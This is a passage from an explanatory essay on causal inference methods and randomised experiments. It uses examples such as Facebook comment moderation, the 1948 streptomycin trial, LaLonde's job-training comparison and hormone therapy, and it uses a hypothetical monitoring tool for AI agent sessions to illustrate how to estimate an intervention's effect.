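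Staggered adoption also causes an arithmetic problem. Suppose two teams would each have ten incidents a month without a safeguard, and the safeguard prevents two incidents in its first month and five in its second. Team A adopts it in month 2 and team B in month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Team B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

From month 1 to month 2, A's incidents fall by two while B's stay level, which gives the correct effect of −2. From month 2 to month 3, B adopts the safeguard and its incidents fall by two, but A's fall by three because its safeguard is still getting better. Using A as the comparison gives an effect of +1, as if the safeguard caused incidents. The standard regression for such data, *two-way fixed effects*, averages these two comparisons and gives −0.5. The true average effect over the months with the safeguard is −3.

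Newer methods, including the one by Callaway and Sant'Anna that the Change.org study used, avoid comparisons with cases that have already adopted the intervention. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) tests this in a simulation that runs each software team with and without AI, so the true effect is known. It includes two-way fixed effects as an example of a method that is biased when effects change over time. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) consider difference-in-differences arguably the most popular design of its kind, but find that practice can be ad hoc outside the simple case of two groups and two periods.

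Parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened without the release, so no data can confirm it. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* (Egami and Yamauchi, 2021) shows how data from several earlier periods help to assess it. If outcomes in Europe and America had been diverging for months before the release, there is little reason to think they would have stopped diverging without it. A company can also choose the order of release at random. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) proves that random adoption dates make the standard estimate unbiased for a particular weighted average of effects, though that may not be the average the company wants.

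### Regression discontinuity

Many safeguards switch on when a risk score passes a threshold. Cases just above the threshold get the safeguard and cases just below don't, although they hardly differ in risk. *Regression discontinuity* compares the outcomes of these two groups.

Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold it hides the comment, and above a higher one it deletes the comment and warns the author. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these thresholds to study whether deleting a comment changes how people behave afterwards. They analysed 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. A randomised trial would have meant leaving some harmful comments up.

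The thresholds are not strict, since users report comments that score below them and other systems exempt some that score above. The formula allows for this:

effect at the threshold = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share of cases treated

If the share of comments deleted jumps from 10% to 70% at the threshold, and later violations fall by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion is −0.06 ÷ 0.6 = −0.1 violations. The key assumption is that nothing else that affects later violations jumps at the threshold.

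For users with no recent violation, deletion reduced the number of later comments hidden or deleted over the next week by 0.12, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. Some of this fall came from people commenting less, as they posted about 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that users later went back to commenting but kept to the rules. The claim that they kept to the rules is well supported, but the estimate for commenting after 28 days was two fewer comments, with an interval from ten fewer to six more, which is too wide to show that commenting had recovered.

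Hiding comments had no detectable effect, but the design measures the effect only at the threshold where Facebook hides comments, and hiding might matter more for worse ones. A comment just below the deletion threshold is usually hidden already, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with leaving the comment visible.

An analyst also has to decide how wide a band around the threshold to use. A wide band includes cases that differ in risk, while a narrow one leaves too few cases. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used comments within five percentage points of the threshold and gave more weight to those nearest it. The design fails when people can control their score. If users know that a safeguard starts at 0.8, careful ones may split a risky job into parts that each score 0.7, and the sessions on either side of the threshold will no longer be alike. The design also can't separate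 the effects of measures that share a threshold. On Facebook, repeat offenders lost their posting rights for a day when a comment was deleted, so for them the study estimates the combined effect of the deletion and the suspension.

### Instrumental variables

The ratio in the Facebook study is a special case of a more general method. An *instrument* is something that influences who gets the intervention but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. Dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the share of cases treated gives the effect of the intervention itself:

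effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) ÷ (share treated when Z = 1 − share treated when Z = 0)

Z is 1 where the instrument is present and 0 where it is absent. The division works because the instrument can change the outcome only for cases whose treatment it changes. If access to a tool leads 20% of workers to use it and raises average performance by one point, those 20% must have gained an average of five points (1 ÷ 0.2).

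The result applies only to cases where the instrument changes whether the intervention is used. It also requires all of these changes to be in the same direction. For instance, there can be no workers who use a tool only when denied access to it.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) applies the method to a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, with access to an AI tool as the instrument and actual use as the intervention. Staff with the lowest earlier customer ratings used the tool at a rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for those with the highest. If access had improved both groups' ratings by the same amount, the effect of use would have been more than twice as large among the best-rated staff. A company needs the effect of access to decide whether to offer the tool, and the effect of use to decide whether to require it. Even then, the estimated effect of use may not hold for staff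 who declined the tool when they had the choice.

Good instruments are hard to find outside experiments. One candidate is the shift leader, since some leaders switch monitoring on more readily than others. Suppose one leader monitors 40% of sessions and another 20%, and their incident rates are 1.0% and 1.1%. The estimated effect of monitoring is −0.1 ÷ 0.2 = −0.5 points. But the leader who monitors more may also be stricter about permissions. If that strictness alone accounts for 0.05 points of the difference in incident rates, half of the estimated effect is spurious. The smaller the instrument's influence on treatment, the more the division magnifies such errors, which usually cannot be detected from the data.

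### Imitating the experiment one would have run

Investigators can also create bias by the way they group the data. Suppose 1,000 agent sessions run for two hours, 10% go wrong in the first hour, and 10% of the rest go wrong in the second. At the one-hour mark, staff switch on a useless monitoring tool in half of the remaining 900 sessions. Of the 450 monitored sessions, 45 go wrong, or 10%. Of the 550 unmonitored sessions, 145 go wrong, or 26%. The tool appears to prevent more than half of all failures because every session that went wrong in the first hour is counted in the unmonitored group.

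Epidemiologists call the first hour *immortal time* because a session could be monitored only if it got through that hour without failing. If we follow both groups only from the one-hour mark, each has 45 failures in 450 sessions.

*Target trial emulation*, a framework that Hernán and Robins developed, helps prevent such mistakes. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. The investigator first writes down the randomised trial that would answer the question, including who is eligible, what the alternatives are, how cases are assigned, when follow-up starts, what the outcome is and how to analyse it. The investigator then imitates each part with the available data. For the sessions above, the trial would enrol every session still running at one hour, switch the tool on or leave it off then, and count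 failures from that point. The data can match everything except the random assignment, which the investigator approximates by adjusting for confounders.

The errors can be large. Hansford and colleagues cite a study that analysed one ovarian cancer treatment in several ways. An analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that at any moment treated patients were 44% less likely to have the outcome. An analysis that imitated an actual trial gave 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with that trial's result.

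Another common error is to include people who were already taking a treatment when follow-up began. An influential observational study found less heart disease among women on hormone therapy than among other women, but a later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to the therapy. Women whom the therapy had harmed early on were less likely to be in the observational study. When Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, they found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

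The untreated group is often the difficult part, because patients who never take a drug have no start date. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes several solutions. An investigator can match each person who starts treatment with an eligible person who had not started by that date, or treat every month as a new small trial and pool the results. When the question is whether to treat within a set period, such as six months, the investigator can put a copy of each patient in both groups, drop a copy once the patient's care departs from that group's plan, and reweight the remaining copies to make up for those dropped.

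Such timing errors are common. Hansford and colleagues report that over 75% of 200 observational drug studies had at least one avoidable bias of this sort. An earlier article with two of the same authors, Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, gives 70%, apparently for the same studies. Describing a study as an emulation doesn't guarantee that it is good. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* reviewed 200 studies described this way and found that they often left out information needed to judge them. Even a perfect emulation doesn't correct for an unrecorded confounder. If staff watched for warning signs in the first hour, starting both clocks at the right moment would still leave the more dangerous sessions in the monitored group.

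### Negative controls

Analysts cannot prove that an adjusted comparison is free of bias, but they can sometimes detect bias by using a *negative control*, an outcome that the intervention cannot affect but that the suspected confounders probably affect. They run the same analysis on this outcome, and any apparent effect beyond what chance would produce must come from bias.

The company can test an adjustment on past events, since a tool switched on today can't change what happened last month. Suppose the system being worked on had an outage in the previous month in 10% of high-risk sessions and 1% of low-risk ones. If the company adjusts for true risk, the outage rate is 2.8% for both monitored and unmonitored sessions, as it should be. If it adjusts for the label that is right 80% of the time, the rate is 5.8% for monitored sessions and 1.3% for unmonitored ones. The tool can't have caused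 this difference, because the outages happened before it was switched on. The company should therefore not trust the same adjustment when it suggests that monitoring causes incidents.

It could not simply subtract the 4.5-point difference from its estimate for incidents, because risk may affect outages and incidents to different degrees. Equal outage rates would have reduced concern about confounders that affect both outages and incidents, but would not have ruled out other confounders. For example, if staff had switched the tool on because of something odd in a customer's request that day, last month's outages would probably not have revealed this.

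## How random assignment isolates one cause

The company cannot trust its records because staff had reasons for switching the monitoring tool on, and it may not have recorded all of them. It can take those reasons out of play. Suppose that for one month the software ignores staff and switches the tool on at random for half of the 100,000 sessions. These are the results to expect:

| Sessions | Monitored | Incidents | Unmonitored | Incidents |
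|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 250 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Low-risk | 40,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 80 |
| All | 50,000 | 290 (0.58%) | 50,000 | 580 (1.16%) |

The bottom row now gives the true average effect, −0.58 points. The company can calculate it without knowing which sessions were high-risk, and random assignment would have split any unrecorded cause between the groups in much the same way.

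### Why the selection bias disappears

A session's potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), depend on the job, the customer, the agent's permissions and much else, but not on a random number that the software draws. Random assignment is therefore independent of both potential outcomes, and so:

E[Y(0) | treated] = E[Y(0) | untreated] = E[Y(0)]

The selection bias is the first of these quantities minus the second, which is zero. The same holds for Y(1), so the effect on the treated equals the average effect, and the simple difference between the two groups estimates it:

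E[Y | treated] − E[Y | untreated] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

These equations describe the average over all possible random assignments. A single assignment can still be misleading. For the six invented patients in the first section, there are 20 ways to choose three to receive the drug. Six of these show no effect, eight show the true effect of one third, and six show an effect of two thirds. The average of the 20 is exactly one third. The doctor in that example treated patients 2, 5 and 6, which is one of the six assignments that show no effect.

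With six patients this is little comfort. With thousands, nearly all the possible assignments give an answer close to the truth.

### What this does to Mill's objection

Random assignment spreads the other causes of recovery, such as rest, diet and constitution, across both groups by chance. These causes still affect the patients, but their combined effect is about the same in each group. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to match individual patients, or know all of a patient's circumstances and either exclude the other causes or subtract their effects, as Mill thought necessary.

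The statistician R. A. Fisher, who worked out the theory of randomisation, wrote that it frees the experimenter from having to estimate "the innumerable causes by which his data may be disturbed". Matthews (2026) quotes the line in the first part of *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials* and also describes a trial from 1835, before Mill's book. Sceptical physicians in Nuremberg numbered and shuffled vials of a homeopathic solution and of a neutral one, then gave them to dozens of volunteers to see whether anyone could tell the difference. Neither the volunteers nor the physicians knew who had which.

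Part of Mill's worry remains, because he expected each cause to contribute only a small share of the outcome, and random assignment does not make a weak cause stronger. A trial of a moderately useful drug still shows only "rather more recoveries". That figure is now trustworthy, but the trial may need a great many patients to distinguish it from chance.

### Fisher's test

Fisher developed his theory in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. Plots in the same field differ in soil and drainage, so a variety of wheat may yield more because it grew on better ground. In a note on his 1926 paper *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher recalled that the station wanted both greater precision and a valid estimate of error, and that experimenters had somewhat confused the two. A regular layout may make a comparison more precise, but experimenters cannot calculate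 how often it would give a misleading result. If they assign plots at random, they know the probability of every possible layout and can make that calculation.

Fisher's best-known illustration, from *The Design of Experiments* (1935), involves a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. *A Puzzle of Sir Ronald A. Fisher* reproduces the set-up, in which she gets eight cups in random order, four made each way, and has to sort them. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone who tastes no difference has a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) of getting them all right. They have a 17 in 70 chance (24%) of getting at least three of the four milk-first cups, so even one mistake would leave the evidence weak. The random order justifies these figures. If the person pouring tended to put the milk-first cups on the left, the lady might do well without tasting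 any difference.

The same reasoning applies to testing an intervention. Suppose a hospital tries a new checking procedure on four of its eight wards, chosen at random. In the next month, these four wards have 3, 5, 6 and 8 medication errors, an average of 5.5. The other four have 7, 9, 11 and 12, an average of 9.75.

1. Assume the procedure has no effect on any ward. Each ward would then have had the same number of errors in either group, so every missing counterfactual is known.
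2. Work out the difference between the groups for each of the 70 ways in which the lot could have fallen.
3. Count how many of these differences are at least as large as the real one. The four treated wards had 22 errors in total, and only one other choice of four wards gives so few (3, 5, 6 and 7, which make 21). That makes 2 in 70, or 4 in 70 if equally large differences in the other direction count too.

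The result, 5.7%, is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference this large if the procedure did nothing. It is just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, even though the treated wards had 44% fewer errors. Statisticians call this method a *permutation test*. It does not require the wards to be a random sample of all wards, or the errors to follow a bell curve. It tests the claim that the procedure changed nothing on any ward, which is stronger than the claim that its average effect was zero.

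### The streptomycin trial

Doctors were slow to adopt random assignment. They usually used *alternation*, in which every second patient gets the treatment, so anyone can work out which group the next patient will join. In a British trial of a serum for pneumonia in the early 1930s, doctors who were supposed to alternate put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. The Medical Research Council, which ran the trial, asked the statistician Austin Bradford Hill to review the draft report. According to Matthews, his review in December 1933 was so damning that the Council would not show it even to the doctors involved.

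After the war the Council tested streptomycin, a new American antibiotic, against tuberculosis. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004) describes the trial from the viewpoint of a doctor who coordinated it at one hospital. Britain had few dollars and could buy only a little of the drug. Some forms of tuberculosis had almost always been fatal, so any recovery from them would show that the drug worked. But patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered on their own. Hill argued that because there was too little streptomycin for everybody, it would be unethical not to compare it with the standard treatment, bed rest.

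The trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with severe, recent disease in both lungs. All had bed rest, and 55 of the 107 also received streptomycin. Hill drew up a series of random numbers for each sex at each hospital, and the assignments went into numbered, sealed envelopes. Someone opened the next envelope only after the coordinating centre had accepted a patient. Three specialists graded the monthly X-rays without knowing who had received the drug, and the patients did not know they were in a trial.

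Within six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients (7%) and 14 of the 52 control patients (27%) had died. *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) puts the difference at 2.72 times its standard error, which gives a p-value below 1%. Crofton gives 15 deaths in the control group, but the figure of 2.72 is correct only with 14.

The gap widened little after that. By the end of the year, 12 streptomycin patients and 24 of the others had died. Many patients on streptomycin improved and then got worse as their bacteria became resistant, especially after the fourth month. A trial that stopped at three months might have made the drug look more effective.

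Hill used random assignment to stop doctors from steering patients into one group or the other. He denied that he got the idea from Fisher, whom he considered "too elaborate anyway for medicine". In his second article, Matthews (2026) argues that Hill never properly understood the theory, whereas earlier writers thought he was a practical man impatient with it. Matthews's evidence is fairly strong. In a memoir published in 1990, Hill still suspected that strict alternation would amount to random assignment. The trial benefited from Fisher's argument anyway, since random numbers let researchers calculate the error whatever their reason for using them.

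### The other causes come back as noise

Random assignment removes the bias that concurring causes produce, but these causes still make outcomes vary from case to case, and chance never divides them perfectly. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically lies from the truth for this reason. For the difference between two proportions, with n cases in each group, it is:

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ n )

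Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates with and without the intervention. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the streptomycin trial, the difference in deaths was about 20 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 34 percentage points. The drug very probably saved lives in those six months, but the trial was too small to show how many.

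Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. For an effect to count as detected at the 5% level, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true effect must therefore be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of cases needed in each group:

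n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

For the monitoring tool, with rates of 0.58% and 1.16%:

n = 7.84 × (0.00577 + 0.01147) ÷ 0.0058² ≈ 4,000

So about 4,000 sessions in each group are enough, and the company has that many in a few days. It would then compare roughly 23 incidents with the tool to 46 without it. With only 1,000 sessions in each group, the power would fall to about 29%. Most experiments of that size would miss the effect of a tool that halves the number of incidents, and those that detected it would exaggerate it, because in a small sample only a large estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

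The effect appears squared in the formula, so weak effects are expensive to detect:

| Share of incidents the tool prevents | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 |
| 25% | 19,000 |
| 10% | 127,000 |

This is what remains of Mill's difficulty, now with a price attached. It gets much worse for very rare harms.

### Reducing the noise

Investigators can leave less to chance by *blocking*, which means sorting cases by something that affects the outcome and then randomising within each group. Hill did this by using separate envelopes for each sex at each hospital. Donald Mainland, an anatomist who taught himself statistics from Fisher's work, recommended blocking in a 1952 textbook. He told doctors to group patients by the obvious sources of bias, such as sex, and let randomisation deal with the rest (Matthews 2026).

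An analyst can get much the same benefit afterwards by adjusting for a measurement X taken before the assignment. The idea is to replace each outcome Y with Y − θX, where θ is a constant. Since chance formed the groups, X has the same expected value in both, so subtracting θX adds no bias. It does change the variance:

Var(Y − θX) = Var(Y) − 2θ Cov(X, Y) + θ² Var(X)

The variance of Y − θX is smallest when θ = Cov(X, Y) ÷ Var(X). It then equals Var(Y) × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between X and Y. For example, if X is a team's error count last month, Y is its count this month, and their correlation is 0.7, the adjustment reduces the variance by 49%, and the experiment needs about half as many teams for the same precision.

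Blocking on risk reduces the number of sessions the company needs by less than 3%, from about 4,000 per group to 3,900, although high-risk sessions go wrong 25 times as often as low-risk ones. Even among unmonitored high-risk sessions, 95% end without an incident, so knowing a session's risk tells the company very little about how it will end. Earlier measurements help most when the outcome varies by degrees and tends to persist, as a test score or a monthly count does.

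### Concealment, blinding and a fixed analysis

A random list protects a trial only if nobody can act on it in advance. If staff at the company can see that the next session will be unmonitored, they may hold back a dangerous job until a monitored slot comes up, which brings back the selection bias even though the list is random. *Concealment of assignment* means that nobody who decides whether a case enters the experiment knows which group it will join. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* points out that a doctor who knows the next assignment may describe the trial differently to different patients, or become choosier about whom to approach.

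Matthews notes that Hill saw a subtler problem. A doctor afraid of favouring one group may overcompensate and favour the other, which Hill thought just as damaging and easier to overlook. Some people doubted that such precautions were necessary when they could see no way for bias to get in. Mainland replied that this was "like trusting that glassware in chemistry is clean because it does not look dirty".

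*Blinding* guards against bias that arises after assignment, when people who know which cases got the intervention may treat them or judge their outcomes differently. In the streptomycin trial, the specialists who read the X-rays were not told which patients got the drug, to guard against biased judgement. This precaution matters less for deaths, which require little judgement. The doctors on the wards knew who was getting the drug, so the trial could not rule out differences in care.

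This problem is worse for the monitoring tool, because the tool also detects incidents. If the company again missed half of the incidents in unmonitored sessions, the recorded rate there would be 0.58%, the same as with monitoring, and even a perfectly randomised experiment would show no effect. The company has to look for incidents the same way in both groups, for instance by having reviewers check a sample of sessions without knowing which were monitored.

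Even with random assignment, analysts can mislead if they choose what to report after they have seen the results. If a tool does nothing and an analyst tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Trying several subgroups or sets of adjustments and reporting the most impressive result also makes a false positive more likely. Investigators prevent this by writing down the main outcome, the sample size and the method of analysis before the data come in.

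### The dispute over what randomisation guarantees

Some philosophers think the case for randomised experiments is overstated. John Worrall has argued that a patient's recovery may depend on indefinitely many factors, so even if each is unlikely to differ much between the two groups, it may be quite likely that at least one does. According to *Randomized controlled trials versus rough set analysis*, Nancy Cartwright defines an ideal trial as one in which every other cause is equally distributed between the groups, and notes that nobody can say how close a real trial comes to this.

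The statistician Stephen Senn has answered that a valid trial does not need balanced groups, because the standard error already allows for chance imbalance. I think he is right, and the monitoring experiment shows why.

With 4,000 sessions in each group, about 800 in each will be high-risk. If chance puts 830 in the unmonitored group and 770 in the monitored one, the expected gap between the groups grows from about 23 incidents to 25, a small increase compared with the gap's standard error of about 8. The number of other factors doesn't matter either, because together they can produce no more variation than the outcomes show, and the standard error is calculated from that variation.

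The standard error describes all the assignments that chance could have produced, but an investigator who sees that the unmonitored group got more high-risk sessions knows which way this particular estimate is probably wrong. The remedy is to adjust for risk, preferably by a method chosen in advance. In small trials, a single unusual case can also distort both the estimate and its standard error.

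Worrall accepts that randomisation stops doctors from choosing who gets the treatment, which was Hill's reason for using it, but regards it as only one way to do this. Other methods of concealed assignment could also prevent that choice, but they would not give the known probabilities on which Fisher's test depends.

Deaton and Cartwright (2018) criticised how people use the results of trials. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarises several of their points, including that an unbiased estimate need not be precise. This is correct. An experiment with 1,000 sessions in each group has a standard error of 0.42 points. Judged by mean squared error, an observational estimate with a bias of 0.1 points and a standard error of 0.06 would typically be much closer to the truth. But the company would have no way of knowing that the bias was only 0.1 points, and in the records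 it began with, the bias was 3.19.

They are also right to object that an average hides variation. Neither a trial of the six patients nor an observational study could reveal that the drug harms patient 6, so the objection is a reason to be careful with averages but not to prefer records to experiments.

The most serious practical objection is that a result may not hold elsewhere. Matthews quotes Mainland as saying that the patients in a clinic are hardly ever equivalent to a random sample of everyone with the disease. Random assignment determines only which of the patients already in a trial get the drug. The streptomycin result came from people aged 15 to 30, and randomization does not guarantee that it holds for those aged 60. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2023 review, likewise holds that random allocation justifies some inferences but not all.

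How well a result carries over to another setting can depend on how it is expressed. Senn (2004) describes *additivity* as the hope that there is some scale on which a treatment makes a nearly constant difference. The monitoring tool lowers the incident rate by 2.5 points in high-risk sessions and by 0.1 in low-risk ones, but it halves the rate in both. Suppose another company's sessions are half high-risk, so that 2.6% of them go wrong without the tool. Subtracting the first company's average effect of 0.58 points gives a predicted rate of about 2%, whereas halving the rate gives the correct prediction of 1.3%. Halving works here only because the example assumes that the tool halves both rates. With a real tool, the second company could not tell from the first company's overall result whether this was true, so it would need evidence from each kind of session or a trial of its own.

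## When observation is enough and when an experiment is needed

Experiments take time and money, and they require withholding the intervention from some cases. If adjusted observational comparisons usually gave the right answer, most experiments would be a waste. Researchers can check how often they do by comparing observational and randomised results on the same questions, treating the randomised result as the standard.

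### Close agreement on average in medicine

*Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) was written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It collects 47 earlier reviews that compared randomised trials with observational studies of the same treatments. It could combine the figures from 34 of these reviews, which covered 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies.

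A *risk ratio* is the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it. For each review, Toews and colleagues divided the risk ratio (or a similar measure) from the trials by the one from the observational studies, so a result of 1 means the two kinds of study agree. The combined result was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.15. If a treatment's risk ratio were 0.80 in observational studies, it would on average be about 0.86 in trials.

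The result varied somewhat between groups of reviews. Some of the observational studies had adjusted for *propensity scores*, which are patients' probabilities of getting the treatment, estimated from their recorded characteristics.

| Reviews | Trials ÷ observational studies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
| Other treatments | 1.06 | 0.93 to 1.20 |
| Propensity scores used | 1.00 | 0.86 to 1.17 |
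| Propensity scores not used | 1.07 | 1.03 to 1.11 |
| Use of propensity scores unclear | 1.13 | 1.03 to 1.25 |
| Results varied little or moderately between studies | 1.06 | 0.96 to 1.17 |
| Results varied a lot between studies | 1.11 | 1.04 to 1.18 |

There is too little evidence to conclude that propensity scores remove the bias. Only seven reviews clearly involved them, and the interval for those seven includes both 1.07 and 1.13. Toews and colleagues rated the certainty of their main result as low, partly because only 11 of the 47 reviews met their main criteria for a low risk of bias.

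### Why the average hides large errors

Suppose that in half of all comparisons the trials give a risk ratio 1.5 times the observational one, and in the other half they give two thirds of it. Since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, the combined result would show perfect agreement, even though every observational estimate was far from the trial's. Adding more comparisons would narrow the confidence interval around 1 without improving any of the estimates.

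A *prediction interval* describes how far apart the results of the two kinds of study are likely to be in the next comparison. Toews and colleagues calculated an interval of 0.81 to 1.44. They could compare the direction of the effect in 28 reviews, and in ten of these the trials and the observational studies probably found opposite effects. But the confidence intervals overlapped in all 28, so chance could explain some of the reversals.

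Each of those figures averages over many studies, which hides some of the disagreement. One of the overviews that Toews and colleagues included looked at 129 individual medical questions from 64 reviews. Its combined ratio was 1.04 (interval 0.97 to 1.11), but its prediction interval ran from 0.63 to 1.71. If observational studies of a new treatment found a risk ratio of 0.80, trials might therefore find anything from a halving of the risk to an increase of more than a third.

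Some of this disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions, not because of bias. Only two of the 129 pairs asked more or less the same question. In nutrition, for instance, an observational study may measure the vitamin D in people's blood while a trial gives them tablets. The prediction interval was much wider for pairs whose questions were only broadly similar (0.45 to 2.21) than for pairs whose questions were closer (0.73 to 1.54). But *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (2025), which paired each of 64 trials with an observational study, found that the risk of bias tended to matter more than the similarity of the question. Its combined ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.10.

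### LaLonde's test

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compares experimental and observational estimates of the effect of job training on the same people. An American programme had offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts, former prisoners and school dropouts. It assigned places at random. In LaLonde's data on 722 men, the experiment showed that training raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

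LaLonde then discarded the control group and compared the trained men with men from two national surveys, using the adjustments economists relied on at the time. Many of the estimates were large and negative, which would have meant that training lowered the men's earnings. The estimates also varied widely with the method, and the usual tests of fit were little help in choosing one. Before the programme, the trained men had earned about $3,000 a year, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the two surveys.

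Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, seemed to show that the observational approach could work after all. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, for whom the experiment gave an effect of $1,794. They got close to that figure by comparing trained men with survey men who had similar propensity scores.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with a range of modern methods. With the larger survey, the raw difference was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were close to the experimental result. With the smaller survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu kept only men with close counterparts in that survey, the estimates were closer to one another but all negative, while the experiment gave +$306 for the same kind of men.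 These estimates were so imprecise that chance could explain the gap. In LaLonde's original sample, without the 1974 earnings, most modern estimates were still negative.

They also ran a negative control, using earnings in 1975, before the training began. Every method found a large negative "effect" on these earlier earnings, even with the survey data that had produced the right answer for 1978. Without the experiment, an economist would have had good reason to distrust the 1978 answer. Agreement between the methods wouldn't have shown that it was right, because they all adjusted for the same recorded characteristics and would all have missed the same unrecorded ones.

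Imbens and Xu conclude that observational methods can sometimes succeed. They reanalysed a survey of lottery players, which included six years of earnings before the draw, as an example of data that pass a negative control. A long record of the outcome before the intervention probably captures much of what makes the groups differ.

### Advertising on Facebook

Advertising is a harder case, because software chooses who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will buy. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 experiments on Facebook, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. The control group never saw the advertisement. Users in the test group could see it, but many didn't, for instance because they didn't visit Facebook during the campaign.

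The researchers imitated an advertiser without an experiment by ignoring the control group and comparing people in the test group who had seen the advertisement with those who had not. They wanted to estimate the *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement raised purchases among those who saw it. For one retailer, the experiment gave a lift of 73%. The raw comparison gave 316%, and matching people by age and sex gave 222%. With the fullest set of data, the adjusted estimates ranged from 37% to 100%, including one of 74%.

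Good data were not enough in some other campaigns. In one, the experiment gave a lift of 2.4%, while the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. In another, the experiment also gave 2.4%, but most of the adjusted estimates were negative. For half of the 15 experiments, the estimates were wrong by a factor of three whichever method the researchers used. They calculated that, for some campaigns, the missing data needed to correct the estimates would have had to explain more than everything they had recorded.

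*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a later and larger study, examined 663 experiments and used machine learning to adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user. The table shows the median lift for two kinds of outcome. *Double machine learning* uses one model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict who buys, while *propensity score matching* uses only the first model.

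| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even with double machine learning, about three quarters of the 1,673 estimates differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain. In the journal version, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) report a median error of 62 percentage points for the final steps, compared with a median true lift of 6%.

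They blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an advertisement, and it typically doesn't keep the details that determined who won. This may explain why observational comparisons work better in medicine. A doctor often chooses between two drugs out of habit, which has little to do with how the patient will fare, whereas advertising software chooses people by their predicted outcome. Staff who switch on a safeguard for the sessions that worry them are also choosing by the outcome they expect, so their case is much closer to advertising.

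### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study reported on 48,470 postmenopausal American nurses followed for up to ten years. After adjustment for age, smoking and other known risks, those taking oestrogen had a 44% lower risk of serious coronary disease than those who had never taken it. The result was biologically plausible, since oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, and many doctors came to prescribe hormones partly to protect the heart.

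The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either two hormones, oestrogen and progestin, or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer had increased and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. Women assigned to hormones had 1.29 times the risk of coronary disease of those assigned to placebo (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). In the final analysis, the ratio was 1.24 over the whole trial and 1.81 in the first year.

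The obvious explanation was confounding, since women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier. The nurses' study had also counted women who were already taking hormones when follow-up began, a timing error that hides early harm. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data by comparing women who started hormones with women who did not, following both groups from that point. They found a ratio of 1.42 for the first two years (interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 for the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18).

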